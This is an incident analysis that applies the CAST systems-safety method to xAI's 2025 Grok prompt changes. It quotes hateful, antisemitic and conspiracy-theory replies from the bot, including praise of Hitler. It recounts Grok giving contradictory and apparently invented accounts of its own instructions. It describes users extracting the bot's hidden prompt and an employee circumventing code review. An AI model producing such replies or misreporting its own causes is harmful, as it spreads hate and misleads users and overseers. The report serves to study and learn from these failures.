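# Grok's 2025 prompt incidents analysed as change-management failures with CAST

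## Background: the Grok reply bot, system prompts and the CAST method

Grok is a chatbot from xAI, the artificial-intelligence company that Elon Musk founded in 2023. Its account on the social network X, @grok, answers other users in public. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1072* records that in May 2025 the account brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) quotes a statement in which xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the bot's prompt. In July the account posted antisemitic replies, and xAI blamed an update to code upstream of the model.

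Both explanations involve changes someone made to a running system. Safety engineers have studied such changes for decades, mostly in aircraft and chemical plants. One of their methods for working out what went wrong is CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory), developed by Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Applying it to Grok requires knowing how the bot composes a reply and what a CAST analysis of an accident involves.

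### How @grok produces a reply

Users on X ask Grok a question by tagging @grok in a post. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) dates the bot's integration into X to 7 March 2025 and analyses 169,137 pairs of prompts and replies from the following twelve weeks. Of those prompts, 79.8% were replies in an existing thread. More than half either requested information (36.6%) or asked the bot to verify a claim (17.8%). A common form of the question is "@grok is this true?" *Fact-check?* (2026) reports that answers usually arrive within seconds, so presumably no employee reads them before they are posted. Bobek and colleagues found that most replies reach few people beyond the one who asked, but anyone who opens the thread can see them.

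When a user tags the Grok account, software collects that post and the posts around it, combines them with xAI's standing instructions, and passes all of this to a language model, which writes the reply that the account publishes. The exact code is xAI's own, so this outline is based partly on how such products generally work. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes the general design, in which a layer of code called scaffolding may use a template to combine the developer's instructions, the user's words and any further context. The upstream code path is the part of the scaffolding that runs before the model and assembles its input.

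The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the operator writes and the model receives before any user's message. It tells the model its role, what tone to take, which tools it may use and how to treat awkward subjects. xAI publishes system prompts in a public repository, which it says covers both its chat assistant and the @grok bot. The files are templates written in Jinja, a small language that can include or omit passages of text depending on settings. *Grok 系统提示词最新完整版* (2025), a repost of the files on a Chinese developer site, reproduces the start of the chat assistant's template. A line about searching the web appears unless a setting turns search off, and a passage about remembering earlier conversations appears only if a setting turns memory on. The reply bot's template probably has similar conditional passages, since it is in the same repository.

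The prompt file a company publishes can differ from the text its model receives. The effective prompt is everything that reaches the model for a given reply: the system prompt with its switches set, any text added by the surrounding code, and the posts the bot is answering. For example, the programmer Simon Willison noted on his blog that a sentence xAI blamed for the July replies does not appear in the history of its published prompts.

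### Why a prompt can change in minutes

A language model's behaviour depends partly on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and partly on the text it receives, including the system prompt. A developer can change the system prompt by editing a text file and releasing it, whereas changing the parameters means gathering examples, running more training on expensive hardware and checking what else has changed. The model receives the system prompt anew for every reply, so an edit takes effect with the first reply after release. Ezell and colleagues make the same distinction in their list of possible causes of incidents, separating training data and learning methods from system prompts and scaffolding, which belong to deployment.

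Companies often change a chatbot's behaviour by editing its system prompt. In September 2024 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude chatbot, added an instruction to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's system prompt about news from after the model's training data ended. It told Claude to state its cutoff date and not call such events unverified or rumours. Ezell and colleagues suggest that users had been getting confusing answers. xAI has made repairs the same way. When users asked its Grok 4 model for its surname, the model searched the web and picked up a viral meme in which it had called itself "MechaHitler". xAI said in a statement, reproduced by Willison, that it had edited the prompts to mitigate the problem and posted the changes publicly.

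None of that required retraining, and a fast method makes sense for fixing an embarrassing answer. But the system prompt goes into every reply the bot writes, so a mistake in it spreads as quickly as a fix. How much damage the mistake does depends on the safeguards between the person editing the file and the public. Leveson's theory deals with these safeguards.

### STAMP: safety as a control problem

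In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson (2011) argues that the older way of explaining accidents, as chains of failures, leaves out many modern losses in which every component did what its designers intended but the combination was dangerous. In a chain of failures, one part breaks and overloads another, which injures somebody, and the remedy is stronger parts or a barrier somewhere along the chain. An engineer can measure a valve's reliability on a bench, but cannot tell whether the valve is safe without knowing what plant it is in.

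Her alternative is STAMP, the Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes. In STAMP, a loss results from inadequate control over a system's behaviour, and a broken part is only one way control can fail. The starting point is the safety constraint, a limit on the system's behaviour that must hold to prevent the loss. For a chemical reactor, the constraint might be that the pressure never exceeds a certain value.

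Leveson's theory applies to a chatbot that posts hateful replies, even though the replies don't injure people the way a reactor accident can. She defines an accident broadly, as an unplanned and undesired loss event, and counts financial and information losses alongside deaths. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, her April 2026 article for the process industry, lists damage to a company's reputation among the losses that her tools can analyse. Because the definition is so broad, the analyst has to start by stating which loss is at issue, since the constraints follow from it.

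Leveson's simplest example of control is a household thermostat. The thermostat is the *controller*, and it acts on the process below it, which is the room. When the room is colder than the chosen temperature, the thermostat sends a command to start the heater, which is a *control action*. A sensor reports the temperature back, which is *feedback*. The thermostat's *process model* contains the room's current temperature, the temperature it should be, and a rule or two about how heating changes it. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020), a set of teaching slides from MIT, describes the process model as the controller's beliefs, and Leveson calls it a mental model when the controller is human. In a safety problem, the safety constraint replaces the chosen temperature as the controller's goal.

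If a hot lamp is placed next to the sensor, the room stays cold even though the sensor and heater work and the thermostat follows its rule, because the process model no longer matches the room. Leveson explains many disasters this way. The captain of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* believed that the doors to the car deck were shut, and left the mooring with them open. In several major accidents, including Three Mile Island, operators received a signal that a valve had moved when the wiring only reported that power had reached it, so they had feedback about the command but not about its effect. Anyone who edits a prompt and sees a message that the release succeeded is in much the same position, since the message doesn't show what the bot now writes.

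Leveson concludes from such cases that any controller needs a goal, a means of affecting the process, a model of the process and a way to observe its state. If one of these is missing or wrong, the result can be an unsafe control action, which means that giving or withholding a command leads to a hazard in a particular context. Leveson also classifies in more detail the flaws that can arise at each point of the control loop.

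Real systems have many control loops, arranged in levels. A legislature constrains a regulator, the regulator constrains a company, managers constrain engineers and operators, and at the bottom someone or something acts on the physical process. Reports, audits and measurements should travel back up. This hierarchy is the control structure. Every controller in it needs a process model suited to its level. A refinery manager has to know the state of the safety equipment, while the head of the oil company needs a coarser picture of all the refineries. In the 2026 article, Leveson adds three terms from management to the loop: a controller has responsibilities, its control actions are its authority, and feedback is part of what makes it accountable.

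Some controls need no controller. Leveson gives the example of a high-power outlet behind a door, wired so that opening the door breaks the circuit. A door sensor that signals a separate device to cut the power could do the same job, but it has far more ways to fail. The same difference exists between a release system that cannot publish an unapproved change and a written rule that employees should get approval first.

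### CAST in five steps

STAMP is a theory of why losses happen, and CAST is the procedure for applying it to a loss that has already happened. A sister method, STPA, is used to find hazards in advance. CAST also differs from many investigations in how it treats people's actions. Leveson considers "cause" a word oriented to blame, and wants accident analysis to focus instead on why an action made sense to the person who took it. If an operator ignored an alarm, for example, the analyst asks why that made sense to the operator.

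In the five steps of CAST, the analyst assembles the basic information, models the control structure, analyses each component's part in the loss, identifies flaws in the structure as a whole, and creates an improvement program. In *Applications of CAST to Understand and Mitigate Risks in AI Systems*, Walsh and Schulker (2025), data scientists at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, apply all five steps to a case from a public database of AI incidents. A health system used a machine-learning model to help decide who got into a program of extra care for patients with complex needs, which had limited places because of the cost. The Black patients it enrolled were significantly sicker than white patients with the same score from the model, which suggested that other Black patients who needed the care were not getting it.

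For the first step, Walsh and Schulker named the loss (death or injury), the hazard (the system does not enrol high-risk patients) and the constraint (the system must enrol them). They then described the events. Developers had trained the model on past insurance claims to predict a patient's future costs, which they used as a stand-in for medical need. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile entered the program automatically, and those above the 55th went to a doctor for evaluation. But some groups use fewer medical services than their health would warrant, so their claims and scores are low and the program leaves them out.

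The second step produced a diagram with administrators and engineers at the top, the algorithm and the doctors below them, and the patients at the bottom. Administrators approve or reject the model, engineers train it, the algorithm enrols patients or refers them, and clinical data comes back from the patients. The third step was to examine what each controller contributed and why.

| Controller | Part in the loss | Why, on Walsh and Schulker's analysis |
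|---|---|---|
| Administrators | Approved a model that predicted a poor stand-in for need | They could not see inside the model and had no feedback on how it did in use |
| Engineers | Chose the stand-in | They knew little of the medical and social context, lacked a better measure, and had no feedback from use |
| Algorithm | Did not assign patients with complex needs to the program | It was in effect predicting claims, not needs |
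| Doctors | Did not assign them either | Enrolment was automatic, they trusted the model, and their own judgements had a similar bias |

As far as we know from the case, nobody in the table broke a rule, and the algorithm did what it was trained to do. The fourth step is to look for patterns across the rows. Doctors, administrators and engineers all lacked information about how the model was performing on real patients, and the algorithm had a great deal of authority to decide alone. Walsh and Schulker point out that giving doctors the final say would work only if the doctors did not share the bias. Their improvement program, the fifth step, would involve medical experts in designing and reviewing the model, have it predict a different quantity (such as the number of active chronic conditions), regularly publish anonymised results, and test other ways to divide the work between doctors and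 the machine.

Some of the details are debatable, and the slides contain no evidence that the recommendations would work. But an investigation that stopped at "biased algorithm" would have led to retraining the model, and no one would have been any better able to see how well it performed.

### Change management

Unlike the care-management model, which was flawed from its first day, Grok went wrong after a change. Leveson observes that accidents usually follow some change in the system or its surroundings. Change management, which she calls "management of change", is the set of procedures that an organisation uses to propose, assess, approve, test and release a change, and to reverse it if necessary. Leveson separates planned changes from unplanned ones. For planned changes, she complains that companies too often skip the procedures they have or follow them loosely. Unplanned changes are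 those nobody decided on, and an organisation can catch them only by watching for signs that its old assumptions are no longer true.

Leveson's main example is a 2014 explosion at a Shell chemical plant at Moerdijk in the Netherlands. Tests had once shown that the catalyst in the reactor did not react with ethylbenzene, the liquid that operators used to warm the reactor during a restart. The catalyst's composition changed over the years, but nobody repeated the tests. Designers and operators still believed that a runaway reaction was impossible, and when one began, the operators read the swings in pressure as normal. The protective devices worked as designed until the reactor burst. A similar catalyst reaction had already caused incidents at other Shell sites, though without an explosion, and she asks why that knowledge had not reached the people at Moerdijk.

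Even there she could only surmise some of management's reasons, although the Dutch Safety Board had published a full investigation report. Grok's public record is much thinner, consisting mainly of xAI's own posts, the prompt files it chose to release and what journalists and users saw on X. Ezell and colleagues list what an investigator of an AI incident would want, including activity logs and access to the system and its documentation, but little of that is public for Grok. Searches in late 2026 turned up no published CAST analysis of either incident. A CAST analysis of Grok therefore has to be reconstructed from public statements. It can identify controls that were missing or bypassed, but it must largely infer what people inside xAI knew and believed at the time.

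## The May 2025 "white genocide" replies and the unauthorized prompt change

Three months before the "white genocide" replies, xAI had blamed an employee for another unapproved edit to Grok's prompt. That edit shielded Musk and Donald Trump from criticism. It caused much less trouble than the May edit, but xAI explained it in more detail, including the employee's motive.

### The February precedent

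In late February 2025, days after xAI released Grok 3, X users found an instruction in the bot's prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". According to eWEEK, the line appeared when someone asked Grok who spread the most disinformation on X and told it to print all the instructions it was following. A user called Wyatt Walls posted the line on 23 February and, according to the Latin Times, said it was in the part of the prompt that returns search results.

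Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI and its head of engineering, confirmed the edit on X. According to *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee* (Nolan, 2025), he said an employee had changed the prompt without asking anyone for confirmation. The employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet", and thought the line would help after seeing negative posts on X. Babuschkin said Musk had nothing to do with it. xAI removed the line after users found it in the live prompt and pointed it out, and Babuschkin counted this as a success, saying "the system is working as it should".

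The employee may have been following the company's own example. The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) reports that in the same week Grok named Trump when users asked who in the United States deserved the death penalty. As a quick fix, xAI added a prompt that stopped the bot from commenting on such cases. Someone who saw that could easily have regarded adding another line as routine maintenance, though nothing public shows what the employee was thinking.

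Babuschkin's account of the review is confusing. He wrote that he wished the employee had talked to him first (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy, 2025, a legal blog), which makes asking sound like a courtesy. But he also said that code reviewers missed the change, and The Decoder took this to mean that it got past them before a larger update. Both could be true if a reviewer approved a bundle of edits that included the line without reading it closely. xAI did not say whether reviewers overlooked the edit or never received it, which are different failures.

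Removing the line did not permanently restore the old answers. In April, when The Decoder repeated the question about misinformation, Grok no longer named Musk or Trump and called the matter inconclusive. xAI said the prompt had not changed, so the outlet suspected that the company was steering the answers in some other way.

### 14 and 15 May, hour by hour

On Tuesday 13 May, Musk shared a video of a South African road lined with white crosses. The person who posted it claimed that each cross stood for a murdered white farmer. Users asked Grok whether this was true, and it answered that the crosses were part of a monument to farmers of any race who had been killed. Gizmodo, which reported this in *Elon Musk’s xAI Says ‘Unauthorized Modification’ Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy*, suspects a connection with what happened the next day but has no proof.

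xAI puts the edit at approximately 3:15 AM "PST" on Wednesday 14 May. California was on daylight time by then, so a literal reading would make it 4:15 by local clocks. Gizmodo read it as 3:15 Pacific time, or 6:15 in New York, which is probably what xAI meant.

Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* places the off-topic replies in the early hours of 14 May, but nobody has published the time of the first one. Aric Toler, an investigative reporter at the *New York Times*, was the first to document the replies that day, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025).

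In the clearest example, reported by 404 Media, the X account of a baseball podcast asked Grok for the statistics of Gunnar Henderson, the Baltimore Orioles' shortstop. Grok answered and then delivered a monologue about attacks on white farmers in South Africa. It also raised the subject with users who had asked about a wrestling match, a video of a fish in a toilet, or how often HBO had changed its name. The Present Age recounts that when one user objected to an answer about the pitcher Max Scherzer's earnings, Grok apologised for going off topic but returned to "white genocide" in the same reply. If the instruction was in the prompt, this behaviour is expected, because the model would have received the instruction again with every reply and a user's complaint could not have removed it.

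Many of the replies did not endorse the claim. The HBO answer, which Nolan and Smith (2025) quote in *Elon Musk’s AI says it was ‘instructed by my creators at xAI’*, said that some people cite farm attacks and the anti-apartheid song "Kill the Boer" as evidence. It added that courts and experts attribute the attacks to general crime, and ended by doubting both sides. People noticed the edit because the replies were irrelevant to the questions. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* makes a similar point and expects later interventions to be subtler. An edit that slanted only the answers to questions about South Africa might have lasted much longer.

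The off-topic replies most likely stopped on Wednesday, but no source supports an exact duration. 404 Media reported that they lasted "a few hours" on Wednesday, and Platformer reported "several hours". *Musk’s xAI Blames ‘White Genocide’ Comments From Grok Chatbot on Internal Tampering* (Gonzales, 2025) conflicts with this, reporting that CNBC could still reproduce the replies on Thursday morning. However, the answer it quotes from CNBC's session is a denial that anyone had programmed Grok to promote the idea of white genocide. When Fortune asked about the topic on Thursday, Grok called the genocide claim "widely debunked".

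The time of the reversal is missing too. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI reversed the modification, and The Decoder reports that the company restored the previous prompt, but neither gives an hour. xAI's statement, as VentureBeat reproduces it, contains nothing about a reversal.

Many of the replies disappeared. Platformer wrote only that "someone" deleted them, and The Decoder thought it was X. When a user asked Grok about the deletions, its answer suggested that X's moderation policies played a role, according to AFP's *Musk's xAI blames 'unauthorized' tweak for 'white genocide' posts* (2025). xAI had bought X in March, so one company controlled both the account and the platform. The deletions may have kept other users from seeing the replies, but they also removed evidence. Much of what remains is screenshots, and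 Landymore, in *Grok AI Claims Elon Musk Told It to Go on Lunatic Rants*, could not verify all of those he saw. Without the deleted posts, outsiders cannot reliably count the replies or identify the first and last.

xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day. It posted its explanation late on Thursday 15 May, and Bloomberg Law's report on it bears a time of 4:50 AM UTC on 16 May, which is 9:50 on Thursday evening in California. The public therefore had xAI's account less than 43 hours after the edit.

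### What xAI explained, and what it left out

xAI's first claim was that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the Grok response bot on X. This located the problem in the reply bot's instructions and not in the model's training. It fits the speed with which the behaviour came and went.

The company then said that the change directed Grok to "provide a specific response on a political topic". It did not name the topic, and the description doesn't fully explain what users saw, because a prescribed answer about South Africa would not by itself make the subject come up under a question about baseball. Perhaps the edit also told the bot to raise the subject everywhere, in which case the bot did what the person who made the edit wanted. Or perhaps that person wanted only to change the answers to questions like the one about the crosses, and badly misjudged how widely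 the model would apply an instruction that was in every prompt. A CAST analyst needs to establish what the person making a change believed about the system, but the public record doesn't show which explanation is right.

xAI also said that the change violated its internal policies and core values, without quoting the policy. Its most informative claim was that it already had a code review process for prompt changes and that someone had "circumvented" it. So there was a control, at least on paper, and somebody had enough access to get a change to the public without passing through it. In February, by contrast, Babuschkin had said that reviewers missed the edit.

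xAI did not disclose who made the edit, what account or tool gave that person access, or how the change got around the review. It also did not publish the exact text of the edit or explain who noticed the problem, when they noticed it, how many replies went out, or whether it had tightened anything after February. Engadget noted that the company also did not say what happened to the people responsible. Gizmodo noted that xAI never explicitly said an employee had made the change, so the statement did not end the speculation about Musk's role, which had started before xAI posted it. The company called its investigation "thorough" but released only a post on X.

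### Grok's own testimony

Journalists and users tried to fill these gaps by asking the bot. On Wednesday and Thursday, several of them got replies that appeared to confirm an instruction from xAI. Grok wrote to Fortune that its creators at xAI had "explicitly directed" it to accept the narrative of "white genocide" as real. On Thursday morning, it gave CNBC the opposite answer. A later reply, quoted by The Present Age, described the story of an instruction as "not accurate" and gave the cause as a technical glitch involving "an over-weighted subset of training data". After xAI posted its statement, Grok gave a user another explanation, that "some rogue employee" had tweaked its prompts.

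These replies cannot all be true. The reply about training data contradicts xAI's account, and a fault in training is unlikely to have appeared and disappeared within hours. The "rogue employee" reply has the same date as the company's statement and contains the same complaint about xAI's values, so Grok was probably paraphrasing the news.

A language model writes text that plausibly follows from its input. If the input includes a system prompt and a user asks for it, the model may copy it correctly or make up something that sounds like a system prompt, and both will read equally fluently. Grok could also draw on posts and articles, and by then many X posts were speculating about tampering. Landymore points out that Grok cited user posts and media reports as evidence in one of its supposed confessions, so some of what it said repeated rumours. Once xAI had restored the old prompt, the edited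 text was no longer in the input. The model keeps no record of the prompts behind its earlier replies, so anything it wrote about them on Thursday or Friday had to come from the conversation, other people's posts or invention.

Such output can still be accurate. In February the bot printed an instruction that seemed too crude to be genuine, and Babuschkin confirmed it. For the May incident, Zeynep Tufekci, a Princeton professor and *New York Times* columnist, got a similar text from Grok as its "verbatim" prompt. It told the model to accept the narrative as real, to acknowledge the complexity of the issue, and to reflect this perspective "even if the query is unrelated". This closely matches the replies, including their hedging. But an explanation the model invented for those replies would match them too, and Tufekci herself warned that the text could be a hallucination. Nobody at xAI has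 publicly confirmed the wording.

Landymore reports a different theory from Colin Fraser, a data scientist who works on trust and safety at Meta. Fraser doubted that the verbatim text was real, though he thought it described roughly what had happened. Grok had referred to a "Post Analysis" in several replies. Fraser guessed that a separate program with access to web and X search was writing this analysis and inserting it into the model's input, and that someone had given the bad instruction to that program. In that case the instruction could have affected Grok's effective prompt without any change to its system prompt. xAI's statement doesn't rule this out, because it referred only to the bot's "prompt", and the separate program would have a prompt too. However, Fraser's evidence also comes from Grok's own replies, so his theory is no better supported than the earlier one.

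### The Holocaust replies

On Thursday 15 May a user asked Grok how many Jews the Nazis had killed. Grok said around six million, citing historical records, but added that it was "sceptical of these figures" because "numbers can be manipulated for political narratives". It also called the scale of the tragedy undeniable. *Rolling Stone* first reported the answer, and The Independent quotes it. Straight Arrow News' *Musk’s Grok caps off a tumultuous May* explains that the six million figure is based on demographic studies from before and after the war and records that Jews made at the time, among other sources.

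The bot's accounts of this reply also conflict. Mediaite's *Elon Musk’s AI Bot Grok Claims ‘Unauthorized Change’ Led to Holocaust Denial* quotes a response that attributed Grok's questioning of mainstream narratives to the edit of 14 May and said that xAI had corrected the problem by 15 May. Another response, quoted in Futurism, described the original answer as "nuanced, not skeptical". xAI did not tie the reply to the edit. The Decoder wrote on 19 May that the company had not clarified whether the two were linked, and two days later suggested that the doubt about the Holocaust was an unintended side effect.

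The timing makes that doubtful. If xAI undid the edit on Wednesday, a reply on Thursday should have come from the restored prompt. Either the reversal happened later than the reports suggest, or it was incomplete, or something else caused the reply. The approved prompt is one possible cause. *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that in May this prompt included an instruction not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media. That instruction could plausibly lead a model to cast doubt on a well-established death toll. If it did, a stricter review of unauthorized edits would not have helped. This is an inference from dates and wording, and xAI has released nothing that would test it. The Decoder found that by 21 May Grok was answering questions about the Holocaust from mainstream academic sources.

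### The three promised measures

xAI's statement of 15 May ended with three commitments. The company would publish Grok's system prompts openly on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, "starting now", so that the public could review every prompt change and give feedback. In February Babuschkin had already described the prompts as open, but users had to coax them out of the bot, and the prompt itself included an instruction never to display it. The new policy went further than those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which disclosed no system prompts for their frontier systems, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025). But readers of the repository see only what xAI uploads, and if Fraser was right about a second program, its instructions would have to be there too. xAI still listed the repository in August 2026, with a last update of 18 November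 2025.

xAI also committed to "additional checks and measures" to ensure that employees "can't modify the prompt without review". It did not describe these checks. Taken literally, "can't" means the release system would block an unreviewed change, which is a stronger promise than a rule against making one.

Finally, xAI said it would set up a 24/7 monitoring team to respond to incidents with Grok's answers that automated systems missed. The wording implies that xAI already had some automated monitoring, but the company did not say whether it had raised an alarm on 14 May. Platformer welcomed the plan, provided xAI followed through, and noted that the company had just missed its own deadline for publishing a final AI safety framework.

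## The July 2025 antisemitic replies and the upstream code update

xAI had published Grok's prompts since May, so reporters could see the company change them over the 4 July weekend. xAI added an instruction not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims, then removed it on Tuesday 8 July, the day Grok praised Hitler. At the end of that week, the company blamed a different change, an update to code upstream of the model, which it dated to about 11 PM Pacific time on 7 July. That code was not in the public repository. The two changes are easy to confuse, partly because the upstream update revived an old instruction that also concerned political correctness.

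### The weekend edit to the public prompt

Musk had been complaining about Grok's answers for weeks. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* reports that in June the bot said right-wing political violence in the United States had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016, and that Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media". He then asked X users for statements that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true", to use in training. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) found many falsehoods in the replies, including the claim that COVID-19 vaccines had caused millions of deaths.

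On Friday 4 July, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly" and that users would notice a difference, but he did not say what the company had changed. The Verge reported in *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’* that xAI added new instructions to the published prompt at 7:01 PM New York time (4:01 PM in California) on Sunday 6 July. The instructions told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as long as the claims were "well substantiated". The Verge added that xAI might have made other changes without publishing them.

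Lucas Hansen, a cofounder of the nonprofit CivAI, gave a different date, telling Fortune's Quiroz-Gutierrez that xAI changed the prompt on Monday. Both dates could be right if xAI posted the file on Sunday and released it to the bot the next day, but the company has not said when the lines took effect.

Later tests suggest that the edit changed Grok's answers. *New York Times* reporters put 41 political questions to Grok through its programming interface, using system prompts from different dates. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* reports the results for a question about whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Grok said it couldn't answer without "neutral statistics" when given the 16 May prompt, but linked the left to more of the violence when given the 6 July prompt. The prompt is the likely cause, though a model can also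 answer the same question differently on different runs. The Decoder mentions no test of what Grok said about Jews.

### The replies of 8 July

The most widely shared reply came on Tuesday, when someone asked Grok "who is this lady?" about a photo. Grok identified the woman as Cindy Steinberg and called her a "radical leftist" who was celebrating the deaths of white children in the recent Texas floods. It then commented on her surname: "Every damn time, as they say." Gizmodo's *‘Round Them Up’* explains that neo-Nazis on X use this phrase to blame Jews for whatever has happened.

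The identification was almost certainly wrong. NPR found what appears to be the same video posted on TikTok in 2021, four years before the floods, and the X account that Grok tagged seemed unrelated to the woman in it. Czopek, citing *Rolling Stone*, writes that a troll account using the name Cindy Steinberg had called the dead children "future fascists". CBS News reported that Grok admitted the mistake several times but kept making antisemitic comments about Steinberg, sometimes in the same conversation. In May, Grok had also apologised for its behaviour and then repeated it.

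Andrew Torba, the founder of Gab, a social network known for extremist content, soon drew attention to the replies. A user asked under his post which twentieth-century figure could best deal with "this problem", meaning Jews, and Grok named Hitler. It endorsed the methods of the Holocaust in answers to further questions. It also called itself "MechaHitler", after a video-game character, and wrote violent rape narratives when users asked for them.

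By Tuesday afternoon Grok was answering only with images, and later those stopped too. xAI says it disabled the bot at approximately 3:13 PM Pacific. At around 4 PM Pacific, the Grok account posted that xAI was removing the "inappropriate posts" and had acted to "ban hate speech before Grok posts on X". xAI also removed the "politically incorrect" line from the public prompt that day, but no report gives the hour.

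On Wednesday Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please and be manipulated". NPR, relying on Reuters, reported that Turkey had blocked some access to Grok, reportedly by court order, and that Poland planned to report xAI to the European Commission. Linda Yaccarino, X's chief executive, announced her resignation the same morning without saying whether it was related to Grok. That night xAI launched its next model, Grok 4, as planned.

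### xAI's explanation

xAI apologised late on the night of Friday 11 July, though many accounts date the statement to 12 July. The apology appeared on the account that the bot itself writes from, but Maginative (2025) judged it to be an official statement and not the model's own output. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces much of it.

According to xAI, the problem began at about 11 PM Pacific time on Monday 7 July, when an update to the code that prepares Grok's input brought "deprecated code" back into use. Deprecated code has been marked as obsolete but not yet deleted. This code appended old instructions to the text that the model received, but the language model itself did not change. xAI called the result unexpected, so it seems that nobody had decided to issue these instructions, which affects how CAST classifies them.

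xAI singled out three of the old lines. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand "the tone, context and language of the post" and reflect that in its response. The last told it to reply "just like a human" and "keep it engaging". So when a user tagged Grok in a hateful thread, the bot had instructions to match the thread's tone and make the reply engaging, and it had permission to offend. xAI said that this led the bot to follow the earlier posts in a thread when it should have refused or answered responsibly.

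The effect may have compounded within a thread. The bot's input includes the posts around a question, which could include Grok's own earlier replies. When a user asked a follow-up question, the model may then have matched the tone of its own antisemitic remarks. xAI didn't describe such a loop, but several of the worst replies answered follow-up questions.

xAI said it identified the three lines through "multiple ablations and experiments". In an ablation, engineers remove one part of a system, such as a single instruction, and run the same inputs again to see whether the behaviour disappears. This is much better evidence than asking the bot why it did something. But xAI published no results, so outsiders can't tell how much each line contributed. It also didn't say whether the "politically incorrect" line from the weekend was in the prompt during the tests. If it was, the tests would show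 that the old lines did harm in combination with it, but not that they would have done the same harm alone.

The company had also changed its explanation. On 8 July it wrote that user reports helped it "update the model where training could be improved", which suggests a problem in the model, but three days later it said that the cause was independent of the model. Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, thought the faulty update was probably a "soft launch" of Grok 4 and that repairing it would probably require retraining, according to Value the Markets' *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments*. After the apology, Engadget found Grok active again and dismissing "MechaHitler" as a bug, which fits a fault in the instructions better than one in the model. But xAI has released nothing that would let an outsider rule out Ringer's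 theory.

### Antisemitic replies from before the update

Grok posted antisemitic replies before the upstream update at 11 PM on 7 July, so the update was not the whole cause. Over the preceding weekend, an X user wrote that enjoying films "becomes almost impossible once you know", and another asked Grok, "once I know what?" Grok answered with a list of complaints about Hollywood, including "anti-white stereotypes" and "forced diversity". When a user asked whether "a particular group" ran Hollywood and injected these themes, Grok replied that Jewish executives dominated the major studios' leadership and that critics saw their influence in the films.

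Gizmodo (2025) shows two of the replies about Jewish executives, dated 6 July. Swindle notes in *Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot Promoted Antisemitic Conspiracy Trope After New Upgrade* that Gizmodo published its report that Sunday, so the date doesn't depend on a screenshot alone. According to xAI, the code brought back the old instructions the next day, too late to influence these replies. Either xAI has the wrong time for the update or something else was already affecting the bot.

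The timing also casts doubt on the most obvious explanation, the public edit to the prompt. Berkowitz (2025), in *Inside Elon Musk's Grok*, dates the first reply about Hollywood to Saturday, a day before xAI published the new lines. Grok may already have been running them, since a company can release a prompt before it posts a public copy. But if Hansen was right that the change came on Monday, something else must have caused the weekend's replies, perhaps whatever Musk had announced on Friday.

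Other replies from that weekend also suggest that more than one thing had changed. A user asked whether Musk had ever had contact with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, and Grok answered in the first person, as if it were Musk recalling a visit to Epstein's house. When users questioned this, it claimed the screenshot was fake, and later apologised for a "phrasing error". An instruction about politically incorrect claims doesn't explain why a bot would speak as its owner. Not every answer moved to the right, either. Berkowitz reports that Grok called electing more Democrats "detrimental" and cited the conservative Heritage Foundation, but it also blamed Trump's budget cuts for the Texas floods.

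The replies on Tuesday 8 July were still far worse than the weekend's. Gizmodo, which covered both, described that day's antisemitism as "much, much higher than usual". In the Hollywood thread Grok had attributed much of its case to unnamed critics, but on Tuesday it praised Hitler in its own voice. This escalation is consistent with xAI's explanation of what happened on 8 July, but the explanation is incomplete, because Grok had already repeated an antisemitic conspiracy theory before the old instructions came back.

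### Replies in threads without extremist posts

The historian Angus Johnston objected on different grounds, arguing that Grok had introduced antisemitic content in threads where nobody else had posted any, and so could not have been merely echoing other users. The Steinberg reply supports his argument. The question "Who is this lady?" was neutral, and Gizmodo and NPR both attribute the remark about the surname to the bot. Engadget also reports that some replies contained Nazi references that users had not prompted.

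xAI's explanation could survive this objection in a modified form. The company wrote that the old code made Grok susceptible to "existing X user posts", and this could include posts from outside the thread. CBS News reported that, according to several users, the bot appeared to be drawing on far-right troll accounts. If Grok had searched X and found posts that used the "every damn time" meme, its effective prompt would have contained extremist text that nobody reading the thread could see. xAI could check this in its logs, if it kept them, but it has not published any.

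Another of the old instructions might explain why the Steinberg reply answered a question about a photo by discussing the Texas floods. The full set, which xAI also posted, included an instruction to mention any "news, backstory, or world event" related to the post. The floods would have fit that instruction, and a troll's comment about the dead children would have seemed like relevant backstory. The instruction doesn't explain the antisemitism, and xAI did not identify it as a cause, so this explanation is only a guess.

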